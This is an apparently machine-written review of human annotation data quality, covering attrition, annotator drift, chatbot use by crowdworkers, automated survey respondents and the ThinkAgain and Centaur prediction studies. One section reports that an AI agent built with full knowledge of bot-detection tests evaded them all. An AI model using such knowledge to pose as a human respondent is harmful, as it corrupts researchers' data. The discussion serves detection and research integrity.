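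*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset for building similar simulations, often called digital twins. Its 2,058 participants answered 500 questions in three rounds. After a two-week break, they repeated 88 of them, which came from experiments on biased reasoning and a study of prices. Everyone stayed in the same version of each experiment so that differences in wording wouldn't be mistaken for changes of mind. The repeats provide a self-agreement rate to compare with each twin's accuracy on the same tasks. For *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), researchers gave people and their twins new questions, then measured the twins' accuracy and the correlation between the two sets of answers.

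Accuracy alone can't show whether a twin resembles its owner, so *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports it separately from two correlations. The first measures whether, on a given question, people with higher answers also have twins with higher answers. The second measures whether a twin's answers rise and fall across questions in the same pattern as its owner's. A twin that always gives the average person's answer will be fairly accurate wherever most people agree, and its pattern across questions will look realistic because it gives high answers where people generally do. But if every twin does this, they all give the same answers and can't show which owners would answer higher or lower. Dividing their accuracy by self-agreement would raise the score without revealing this problem.

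## Observation of online participants and annotation teams over time

An organiser can measure self-agreement only in people who come back. While a collection runs, some participants leave, those who stay get faster or more tired, and a few start asking chatbots for the answers. Researchers who observe a working team see all these changes at once and can rarely assign any of them at random, so most of the patterns they find have several possible explanations.

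### Who stays

Suppose 50 participants get 80% of images right, another 50 get 60% right, and nobody improves. The less accurate participants win fewer prizes and leave sooner.

| Session | People who get 80% right | People who get 60% right | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 70% |
| 2 | 45 | 30 | 72% |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 76% |

The organiser sees a gain of six points because lower-scoring people dropped out. The 50 people who completed all three sessions already averaged 76% in the first one, so their average did not change. Dropout can also distort preference data. If people who like short replies find the work tedious and leave, the share of choices for long replies rises without anyone changing their mind.

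Following the same people over time can lead the organiser to underestimate fatigue. If tired participants quit just as their accuracy starts to fall, the ones who remain look steady.

Drop-out can also bias an experiment, because random assignment only determines who starts in each group. If discouraged novices leave the group that sees "wrong" after each mistake, that group will end up more accurate even if nobody learned from the feedback. Organisers should therefore report how many people left each group and compare their early answers with those of the people who stayed.

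Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* that, of 767 Prolific workers who had donated their ChatGPT histories to an earlier study, 425 (55%) also shared their Prolific records when recontacted. People who declined used ChatGPT about as often each day as people who agreed, which is some evidence that the heaviest users weren't especially likely to decline. Sharing records is a bigger request than returning for another hour of labelling, so 55% is a poor forecast of how many people would return for an ordinary second session.

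Some organisers deliberately select participants. *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data* (Celebi, Exley and colleagues, 2026) recommends recruiting broadly for a first study and then inviting back only the participants who gave high-quality answers. This is sensible for annotating cell images, but for preference data the entry test should measure attention rather than agreement with the majority.

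### Running the same task again

Qarout, Checco and colleagues (2019) repeated the same crowdsourcing tasks over time and on different platforms. Under some conditions, data quality differed significantly between platforms but stayed stable over time within a platform. Workers choose where they work, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a platform's rules and interface from the effect of the people it attracts. An organiser who switches platforms partway through a study changes both, and may mistake the resulting difference in data for drift. The study also predates ChatGPT, which participants can now use to answer tasks, so the stability it found may not hold now.

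In *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) argue that repeated data collection should become routine. They propose measuring how well raters agree within each round and then comparing results between rounds, and they tried this on nine existing collections. The comparison matters because raters can agree closely within each round but give different answers from one round to the next. Such a change need not mean that quality has fallen, and they cite evidence that major public health events affected the words people used to describe others' identity and body weight.

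### Three annotators over seven batches

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students, all native speakers of Setswana, who labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students practised on 65 tweets and then worked through seven batches of 500, while the software recorded the time of every label.

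The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in practice to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured by a version of kappa where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With five labels, this means two annotators agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

The timing suggests that faster annotation did not cause the drop in agreement. The annotators sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most between the fourth and fifth, when their speed had already levelled off. They had also spent about as long on tweets where all three agreed as on tweets where they didn't. People get faster at any repetitive task, so speed alone is a poor warning sign.

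Runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4–1.5 labels to 1.7–1.9, mainly for two of the annotators. Abdulmumin and colleagues read this as a sign of labelling on autopilot. A change in the tweets could have the same effect, though. If labels come in random order, the expected run length is

average run length = 1 / (1 − sum of squared label shares)

The final dataset is about 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. A batch with 60% neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive tweets would give 1.9, even with an attentive annotator. To account for this, an organiser can shuffle each person's labels within a batch many times and check whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones.

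Agreement was most strongly related to how far apart in time the three annotators had labelled a tweet:

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| An hour to a day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

A tweet doesn't become harder because someone else labelled it last week, so the time gap must be a proxy for another factor. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that annotators who work at the same time share a context and have similar energy. They also note that the later, more scattered batches coincided with tests and the end of the semester. Another possibility is that the annotators sometimes sat together, where they could talk even though the software hid their labels from one another. Three people working separately at 10 to 20 seconds per tweet would soon drift more than a minute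 apart, yet all three labelled 901 tweets within a minute of one another.

The study had only three annotators and no random assignment, so its data can't separate the effects of exams, fatigue, conversation and changes in the tweets. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend short, shared time windows for each batch. But if the early agreement came from conversation, shared windows would raise kappa without improving the labels. Randomly assigning some batches to shared windows and others to separate ones would help to identify the cause, as long as the annotators couldn't confer.

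### Direct and indirect contact with the organiser

Large companies often hire annotators through a contractor and never speak to them. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of annotators at IBM over about a year. Seven internal annotators could message and meet the researchers. Forty external annotators received instructions and feedback only through a representative of their own company.

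Both groups wrote test conversations for a chatbot that answers from retrieved documents. They asked it questions, searched for better passages and corrected its replies. A good conversation was difficult for the chatbot, so it needed many corrections and drew on many different passages.

In the pilot, the groups did about equally well, with 1.5 corrected replies per conversation for the internal group and 1.1 for the external group. Both groups were then told that their questions were too easy. In the main phase, internal conversations averaged 7.0 corrected replies and 17.1 different passages, compared with 3.0 and 7.3 for external ones. Much of this gap comes from internal conversations being longer, at 7.6 turns versus 4.2. Per turn, the internal group corrected 0.92 replies and the external group 0.71.

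Reviewers then accepted 87% of the internal conversations and 69% of the external ones, even though the contractor had already rejected 309 of its first 800. However, the reviewers were the internal annotators, who may have preferred their own group's way of working.

The groups' similar start is the best evidence that contact mattered, because it suggests that they diverged only after the feedback. But internal annotators also earned an hourly wage, while external annotators earned money only for accepted conversations and so had a reason to finish quickly. External annotators reported taking 30 to 45 minutes per conversation, compared with 60 to 75 for the internal group. Six of the seven internal annotators were over 60, and most had far more experience than the external annotators. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that this was not a controlled study. A fair test would give half the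 external annotators direct contact and keep everyone's pay the same.

A later survey suggests that practice can't replace direct contact. Three of the ten external annotators who had each written more than 100 conversations still described the steps in the wrong order, while all seven internal annotators got the order right. The researchers also found that the external group's early mistakes were often ones that internal annotators had already asked about, so even a few people with direct contact can help an organiser fix the instructions for everyone else.

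This task had a written standard. When an organiser wants annotators' own preferences, the same contact could pull their answers towards the researchers' views, as Coyne feared with Anthropic's Slack channel.

### A proposal to audit annotators' state of mind

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The recorded preferences would then partly reflect the annotators' working conditions, and better instructions wouldn't fix this.

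If moods varied independently around a stable preference, they would average out over many judgments. A shift in one direction doesn't:

change in recorded preference = share of judgments made under strain × shift in those judgments

For example, if strain affects 20% of judgments and makes annotators 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the recorded share rises from 50% to 53%. In the usual preference formula, the comforting reply's score then rises by 0.12 relative to the other. Training the chatbot on these scores can enlarge the effect. In an idealised model, the odds of the comforting reply are multiplied by

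e^(change in score difference / penalty)

where the penalty controls how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. With a penalty of 0.1, a change of 0.12 makes the odds about 3.3 times higher.

Annotators who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing material may also shift together. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent people. The correlation makes the average shift much harder to measure, but doesn't make it larger.

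These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not yet tested any of their five predictions. The most direct one is that annotators' preference for validating replies grows with their exposure to distressing content, and testing it requires records that only the companies hold. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, whose work differs from comparing replies.

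The planned pilot would run 200 prompts through three versions of an open model, Tulu 3, to see whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It can't test the effect of strain on people, because another AI model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3.

Company records would help, but they would not rule out other explanations. A run of distressing prompts may change the next judgment through a contrast effect, and comforting replies may be better answers to such prompts. An experiment could randomly assign annotators to distressing or neutral material and then have them all compare the same replies. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest something similar but warn that deliberately stressing people requires ethical review.

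### Participants who ask a chatbot

Most estimates of chatbot use rely on participants' own reports or on software that tries to detect AI-generated text. Sehgal and colleagues got better data by matching the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 people, who all used it at least weekly, to 712,930 Prolific submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. They then used a classifier to assess whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

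The group used ChatGPT in 1.0% of submissions, with no detectable rise over the three years. The 21 heaviest users, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of these submissions. Even they seem to have used ChatGPT in only 5% or 6% of their work, judging from how much the overall rate falls when they are excluded.

About 68% of the 408 people had used ChatGPT for a study at least once. This figure is less reliable than the 1% because each person had made about 1,750 submissions on average, so even one false alarm per 2,000 submissions could wrongly mark a large share of people as users. In a separate survey of 2,500 workers, only 11% admitted to ever using AI when asked directly, and the estimate was 14% with a method that hides individual answers.

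About half of the assisted submissions included a choice, a rating or an exact answer, the formats that most labelling tasks use. More than half included a subjective response, such as an attitude or a preference. Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and came with instructions clearly banning AI.

The 1% is an average over more than 127,000 studies, and the rate in a labelling project could be well above or below it. Participants used ChatGPT more in longer studies, so long labelling sessions may see more of it. Sehgal and colleagues also couldn't observe the use of other chatbots, which most of these participants also used. On the other hand, they studied only weekly ChatGPT users, who probably ask chatbots for help more often than other workers do.

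How often participants use AI to write their answers seems to depend heavily on the platform. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed roughly 50 people per condition about drones in the summer of 2025. They suspected under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk of using AI to help write their answers, but had no way to confirm this. When they asked a Prolific group not to use AI, they suspected no one, but a fall from fewer than five people to none could easily be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the data worse.

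### Automated respondents

Programs that complete whole surveys are a separate problem from people who ask a chatbot about one question. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built such a program and showed that it could give coherent, plausible answers and pass standard checks. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent response came from a human.

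Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing a survey from a link is much easier for an automated respondent than remaining on a platform, where it would need an identity, a credible history and behaviour that raised no suspicion over many studies. One author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal rejected their reply. The distinction is still useful and should reassure organisers who recruit the same people repeatedly, but it leaves out the simple case of a real person with a verified account who lets a program do the work.

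In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured how often respondents fail tests designed to catch AI. They tried 12 tests on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several AI agents, then kept the five that best distinguished the people from the agents. The table shows who failed at least one of the five.

| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
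|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Each platform sample had between 76 and 205 people, so small differences mean little. Prolific's rate did not differ significantly from that of people tested in person. Some of those who failed were probably humans who had pasted in text or looked up an answer. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their tests may miss people who get a little help from a chatbot.

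*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) found far fewer AI agents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. The study recruited people with high approval ratings, which probably lowered the rates.

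The three figures for Mechanical Turk (16%, 41% and over 80%) measure different things, from full automation to any suspected help with writing. Gordon thinks the flagged Mechanical Turk responses came mostly from old-fashioned scripts, because the responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. Modern chatbots did better than people on nearly all of the study's quality measures, so an organiser who looks only for careless answers will miss chatbot responses.

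### How well the countermeasures work

Detection methods mostly rely on how a respondent uses the page or on tasks that people and AI systems handle differently. Zhang and colleagues' tests detected every unassisted agent whose designer didn't know the tests. They never detected an agent built with full knowledge of them, but that agent took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run to earn a $1 payment.

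The effort of building an agent protects a one-off survey better than a long collection, because someone who faces the same checks every week has time to learn them and can spread that effort over thousands of labels. Zhang and colleagues recommend changing the checks regularly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, similarly found that removing bogus respondents generally improves data, but that no single method reliably solves the problem.

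Platforms also verify identities and sell their own checks. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, reports that its check for automated respondents, launched in February 2026, was 100% accurate in internal testing. In Gordon and colleagues' study, Prolific's tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. With these sample sizes, the true error rates could be as high as about 2.4%. The 125 surveys also came from only five AI systems, so they provide little evidence about how well the tool detects others. Westwood objects that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool.

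According to Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?*, the company refunds twice the cost of any submission that its check identifies as automated. The guarantee gives organisers no evidence about agents that the check misses, because those agents trigger no refund. Prolific's separate check for AI-written answers covers only free text, not the choices and ratings that Sehgal and colleagues found in half of assisted submissions.

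Because a few people account for most of the assistance, Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining warning signs about each worker across studies. This approach suits long collections because they produce many answers per person. A false accusation also harms a regular worker more, so a human should review the evidence before anyone loses pay.

### False consistency and false changes of mind

Chatbot answers are especially damaging to repeated judgments. Lin (2026) warns in *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* that when a chatbot shapes how people arrive at their answers, the data look human but carry the model's systematic distortions. Asking the same question twice may not expose these distortions, because the model may repeat them.

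Suppose that people who judge pairs of replies themselves make the same choice 70% of the time when they see a pair again, and a chatbot does so 95% of the time. If a quarter of participants hand both sessions to the chatbot, overall self-agreement rises to 76%. The organiser may conclude that people's preferences are more stable than they are, and set the noise ceiling too high. Removing the least consistent participants would make this worse, because honest people would be removed and the chatbot users kept.

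Now suppose the company behind the chatbot releases a new version between the two sessions, and it agrees with the old one on 80% of pairs. Overall self-agreement is then just under 73%, although no participant has changed their mind. The average preference can shift too. If the old version chose the longer reply 70% of the time and the new one chooses it 50% of the time, the share of choices favoring the longer reply falls by five percentage points across the whole dataset. Such releases are frequent. Xu and Malkin note that every major provider released new models between the end of their data collection and the end of their analysis.

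A participant who starts using a chatbot halfway through creates a similar problem. When the task is judging blood cells, a sudden rise in accuracy could look like learning, and a recalibration curve fitted to the person's earlier answers would no longer apply to the later ones. Judgments of chatbot replies have no answer key, so researchers could not detect the change by measuring accuracy.

None of these studies measured how often chatbot users repeat their answers, so the size of the distortion is unknown. Organisers can at least record the date of every answer. If several participants' preferences shift in the same direction within days of a model release, they are more likely to be using the same chatbot than to have all changed their minds. Organisers can also ask people whether they used AI in each session, without threatening their pay, though the gap between Sehgal and colleagues'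 survey and their chat records suggests that many won't say.

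## Two datasets built so that models could learn how people judge

ThinkAgain and Psych-101 were used to train models to predict what a particular person would answer. The aim was to learn about the people, whereas organisers usually collect judgments to learn about the items, such as which cells are cancerous or which reply is better. ThinkAgain was a web app that collected quick and careful answers to the same questions. Psych-101 compiles records from existing psychology experiments.

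### Predicting a careful answer from a quick one

Some judgments that developers would like to automate take people hours. For example, a student checking whether a recorded lecture is accurate may have to track down its sources. If each label takes five hours, collecting millions of them is impractical. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) proposed collecting a small number of slow judgments and many fast ones. A quick guess often approximates the careful answer, so a model might learn when it can use the guess instead.

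Ought, the research organisation that ran ThinkAgain with the University of Oxford, also had a longer-term aim for the project. Its page *Predicting Slow Judgments* describes the work as a simplified test for AI alignment. An AI system that acts on people's considered views has to predict those views, and it should detect when its predictions are unreliable so that it can request guidance.

ThinkAgain had two main tasks. In the estimation task, participants judged statements such as "weight of a blue whale in kg < 50,000" without looking anything up. In the political task, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists and could search the web. Professional fact-checkers at PolitiFact provided the correct answers for the political task. Participants chose one of 20 probabilities that the statement was true and aimed for the lowest squared error.

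Every participant answered each question in three stages. For estimation, they had 15 seconds to give a first answer, another 60 seconds to revise it and then another 180. For political claims, the limits were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. Participants could finish early, but they could spend up to just over four minutes thinking about an estimation question, or eight minutes researching a political claim, before giving their slow answer.

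Evans and colleagues ran a pilot on Mechanical Turk but couldn't find a way to pay people that encouraged honest effort. Participants could earn almost as much by giving a safe answer of 50%, and a larger reward for accuracy would have given them more reason to look up the answers.

Ought turned to volunteers from social media who wanted to improve their probability judgments, and offered feedback on accuracy and calibration as the main reason to take part. But the typical volunteer answered five questions per task, and estimating one person's calibration often takes 100 or more. Most people left before the feedback could help them much. A third task, in which researchers rated machine learning papers and received reading recommendations in return, attracted too few volunteers to be usable.

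| | Estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| People | 619 | 594 |
| Questions | 2,379 | 1,769 |
| Median questions per person | 5 | 5 |
| Slow judgments per question | 2.6 | 1.5 |

(The last row assumes that a third of the judgments in each task were slow. Evans and colleagues also report averages of 12.9 and 6.4 questions per person, although their totals imply about 10 and 4.5.)

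### The prediction test

The models had to predict each person's slow answer to a question. Evans and colleagues scored them by

model's error = average of (person's slow answer − model's prediction)²

The researchers also trained the models with many of the slow answers hidden, to imitate a project that buys mostly quick judgments. In the most extreme case, they kept the slow answers for only 3% of the answered questions, which left fewer than 190 slow answers in the estimation task.

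| Method | Estimation, all slow answers | Estimation, 3% of slow answers | Political claims, all slow answers | Political claims, 3% of slow answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 50% every time | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Best model | 0.098 | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.127 |

With all the slow training answers, the best model's error was 29% below the baseline for estimation and 10% below it for political claims. With only 3% of those answers, the best model kept about two-thirds of this improvement. This looks promising for using quick judgments, although the quick and slow answers were very similar, which made it easy to replace one with the other.

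The test also didn't match the project's stated aim. For each slow answer in the test set, Evans and colleagues hid the same person's second answer to that question, and 80% of the time they hid the first one too. For most test questions, then, the models couldn't see the person's own quick guess and had to rely on other people's answers to the question and the person's answers to other questions. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well someone's first guess predicts their own careful answer.

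When models were given all the slow answers, the best one was a simple regression that pooled everyone's answers to the same question and ignored the question's wording and who was answering. This helps to explain why it did worse on political claims, where there was often nobody else's answer to pool. It also couldn't have predicted answers to a new question.

### Two kinds of error

A model's error in predicting people's judgments is easy to confuse with people's error in judging the truth. If someone gives a true claim a probability of 70%, their squared error is 0.09. A model meant to predict that person's answer has no error if it predicts 70%, but a squared error of 0.09 if it predicts 100%, even though the claim is true.

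Evans and colleagues included such a model for comparison. Their "clairvoyant" model knew the correct answers and predicted that everyone would give them with complete confidence. Its error is therefore the same as people's average squared error against the truth, which makes it possible to compare the two kinds:

| | Estimation | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Best model's error in predicting people | 0.098 | 0.123 |
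| Error from predicting that people say 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| People's error against the truth | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Error against the truth for someone who always says 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The best model's 0.098 doesn't mean that it was better than people at estimation, because it was never trying to estimate anything.

Even with up to eight minutes and a search engine, the people themselves were barely more accurate on political claims than someone who always says 50%. The 50% baselines imply that these slow answers were typically about 37 percentage points away from 50%. If people that confident had been perfectly calibrated, their errors would have been about 0.11, so overconfidence cancelled most of the benefit of what they knew.

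### Three failures

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good test of the idea, and identified three problems.

The quick and slow answers were too alike. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. People often started at 50% and became more confident in one direction or the other, while those who started out confident seldom changed their minds. The design may have contributed to this, because participants revised an existing answer and could leave it unchanged. Someone who left it unchanged could have thought for three minutes and been satisfied, or could have just moved on to the next question. Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that need more thinking or research, and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little, because people won't do more work if it seems unlikely to help.

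The data were too noisy to show differences in accuracy between people. The researchers ranked participants on a random half of their answers and checked whether the ranking held in the other half. They couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally accurate. This isn't surprising with so few answers per person. Someone who gets 70% of questions right has a standard error of about 20 percentage points after five questions. If people's true accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 points, the best estimate of that person's accuracy gives their own record only 8% of the weight and the group average the rest.

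The answers also contained little information, because many questions were so easy that people answered 95% or more, or so hard that they stayed close to 50%. Evans and colleagues suggest collecting many more answers per person, adding practice questions and asking for richer responses, such as a rating or a written review. They also suggest asking about people's own opinions, which can differ more between individuals.

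The third problem was that the models couldn't use the questions' content. Some questions were much harder than others, but predicting which ones people would find hard takes knowledge of both language and the world. The language models that the researchers tried in 2018 had fewer than 2,500 questions to learn from, and they overfitted, learning accidental details that didn't help with new questions. The researchers proposed either collecting millions of questions, mostly with quick answers, or choosing a task that suited existing language models.

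Today's language models make the first of those remedies much less necessary, since they have already learned a lot about whales and American politics from other text. But a useful model also has to predict which questions mislead people. Evans and colleagues tested a model that was given the truth value of each statement and predicted the average answer to statements of that kind. Its error was 0.112 on political claims, better than any ordinary model, but 0.111 on estimation, worse than the simple regression.

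A better model can't make up for volunteers' short thinking time or missing answers. Chatbots have also made the Mechanical Turk problem worse, because participants can now get help with either task in seconds. Ought has discontinued the app, but the data and code are still available in the project's public repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*.

### Psych-101 and the Centaur model

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) avoided the recruitment problem by using data that other researchers had already published. Its dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, an average of about 178 per person, although the number varies between experiments.

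The researchers turned each participant's complete session into a text that starts with the instructions and then describes every trial in order, with marks around the participant's choices. The text includes any feedback the participant received. In a slot machine experiment, the points won or lost appear after each choice. In an experiment where people predict the weather from cards, the text includes whether each prediction was right. When people pick the odd one out of three objects, they get no feedback, so the record continues with the next three objects.

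To make Centaur, Binz and colleagues trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict the marked choices. They left the model's original parameters unchanged and trained a set of added ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Training took about five days on one graphics processor.

They trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. They scored each model by the average logarithm of the probability it assigned to the choices people made. The table converts these averages back into probabilities. The cognitive models are established psychological models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment.

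| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar experiment with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Slot machines with three options, a number not used in training | 66% | 54% | 38% |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It also improved on Llama in logical reasoning, which they had deliberately left out of the training data. In one of six further tests on new experiments, the improvement was not statistically significant.

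The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Researchers normally fit these models to each participant separately, but this comparison used one set of parameter values for everyone. The values for the three-option slot machines came from an experiment with two options. A probability of 38% is little better than guessing.

### What Centaur learns from earlier choices

Binz and colleagues also compared Centaur with a noise ceiling in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Centaur did substantially better than the estimated ceiling, which is meant to be the highest score a model can reach. It could do so because the usual calculation treats each answer as independent of the others, while Centaur was given the person's earlier choices. Someone who has taken the immediate reward ten times will probably take it again.

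When the researchers showed Centaur each question on its own, it only matched the cognitive models, at roughly half the estimated ceiling. Its advantage in these two experiments therefore came from the earlier choices.

Earlier choices can be informative because they reveal something about the person, such as impatience, or because they reveal a habit of pressing the same key or alternating between two. Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that Centaur relies too heavily on the sequence of earlier choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when Xie and Zhu removed the task description, but on other tasks it did worse than those models when they removed the earlier choices.

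Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further with the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. They tried three changes:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of each trial. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to choose the letter J. Centaur largely ignored it, and again beat the cognitive models on all four.
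- They removed everything except the sequence of choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and uses superficial statistical patterns. The third result is strong evidence that such patterns exist, because nothing else was left in the record. The other two results are weaker evidence. A description such as "You get a tree with level 4 of leafiness", followed by the points won, would tell most people what the task was. Centaur was also meant to predict what the participant would do, not to obey the instructions. If the record shows someone pressing other keys despite an order to press J, the sensible prediction is that they will keep doing so.

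Centaur did predict significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it wasn't relying on key presses alone. Liu and Ding accept this and say their results don't invalidate the general approach.

### Predicting people and imitating them

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole session, in which the model continues from its own choices and their results. Generating a session is a problem for a model that relies on a person's earlier choices, because there are none to follow.

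They illustrate the difference with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%. After 50 trials, the payout rates swap. Someone who learns will mostly stay with one machine, switch soon after the swap and then stay with the other. A model that always predicts the person's last choice will be right on nearly every trial, but if it plays by itself, it will never switch.

Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but it adapted less to the swap when it played alone, and in some runs it never adapted. The choices it had to predict came from a simple learning model rather than people, so this part of the study is only indirect evidence about human behaviour. In a second task, which used human data, participants chose between two machines and had either one or six free choices left. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they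 learn, but Centaur's own play didn't show this effect. On a card-sorting test that wasn't in its training data, Centaur was worse than a specialised model at both predicting and generating choices.

Binz and colleagues had also run the task with one or six choices and reached a more favourable conclusion. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points in their simulations, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored to a similar degree. Binz and colleagues compared overall rewards and a summary measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players picked the better machine as their choices ran out. Two players can earn similar totals in very different ways, so comparing average rewards is a weak test of whether a model behaves like a human participant.

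Other critics object to the claim that Centaur is a step towards a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought, and would probably fit any data with statistical regularities, human or not. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that the model isn't bound by basic human limits and behaves implausibly when given absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike people's. The dispute continued in 2026 with *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*.

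A developer who only wants to predict annotators does not need a theory of the mind, and *Centaur: A model without a theory* itself calls Psych-101 a valuable resource. Centaur's reliance on a participant's earlier choices matters more in practice. It is harmless when the organiser wants to predict that participant's next answer, but it is a problem when they want to simulate a study before recruiting anyone.

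### A larger collection with personal details

The original paper had already partly addressed these criticisms by testing questions one at a time and letting Centaur play alone. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) returned to the subject in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* with a larger dataset, Psych-201, though they didn't present it as a reply to the critics. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, Psych-201 covers about 208,000 people and 26 million responses, and includes details such as age, nationality and questionnaire scores.

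Centaur again predicted people's choices much better than other models did, even on tasks outside its training. This supports the claim that it learned something general, but that could be either how people approach tasks or how their choices tend to follow one another, since habits such as repeating a choice also occur in new tasks.

The study also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the assistants that developers make from them through further training. The base models predicted people better in nearly every comparison, and the gap was larger in newer generations. Binz and colleagues suggest that the further training pushes models towards helpful or correct answers and away from human mistakes. ThinkAgain's clairvoyant model, which had every correct answer, predicted people far worse than a model that always predicted 50%, which shows why such a push would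 make predictions worse.

Adding personal details to the record made almost no difference to predictions for individuals. Demographic details had also helped very little in the earlier simulations of survey respondents, while long interviews had helped a lot. In Psych-201, personal details may have added little because, after a few dozen trials, a person's own choices predict their next one better than their age does. The details might help more with the first few answers, before the model has seen many of the person's choices.

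### More people or more answers from each

Models could learn much more from Psych-101 than from ThinkAgain, partly because it is far larger and partly because of what it collected from each person. In ThinkAgain's estimation task, people gave 30 judgments on average, made up of three versions of their answer to each of about ten questions. Psych-101 has 178 choices per person, mostly from separate trials of the same task, which is enough for a model to pick up an individual's habits during the session. Centaur could therefore predict the choices of people it had never seen, without a profile or an entrance test.

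An organiser with a fixed budget has to choose between recruiting more people and collecting more answers from each person. The table shows two ways to divide 6,000 answers, assuming that people are right 70% of the time on average and that their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points.

| Design | Standard error of the group's accuracy | Standard error of one person's accuracy |
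|---|---|---|
| 1,200 people, 5 answers each | 0.6 points | 20 points |
| 30 people, 200 answers each | 1.2 points | 3 points |

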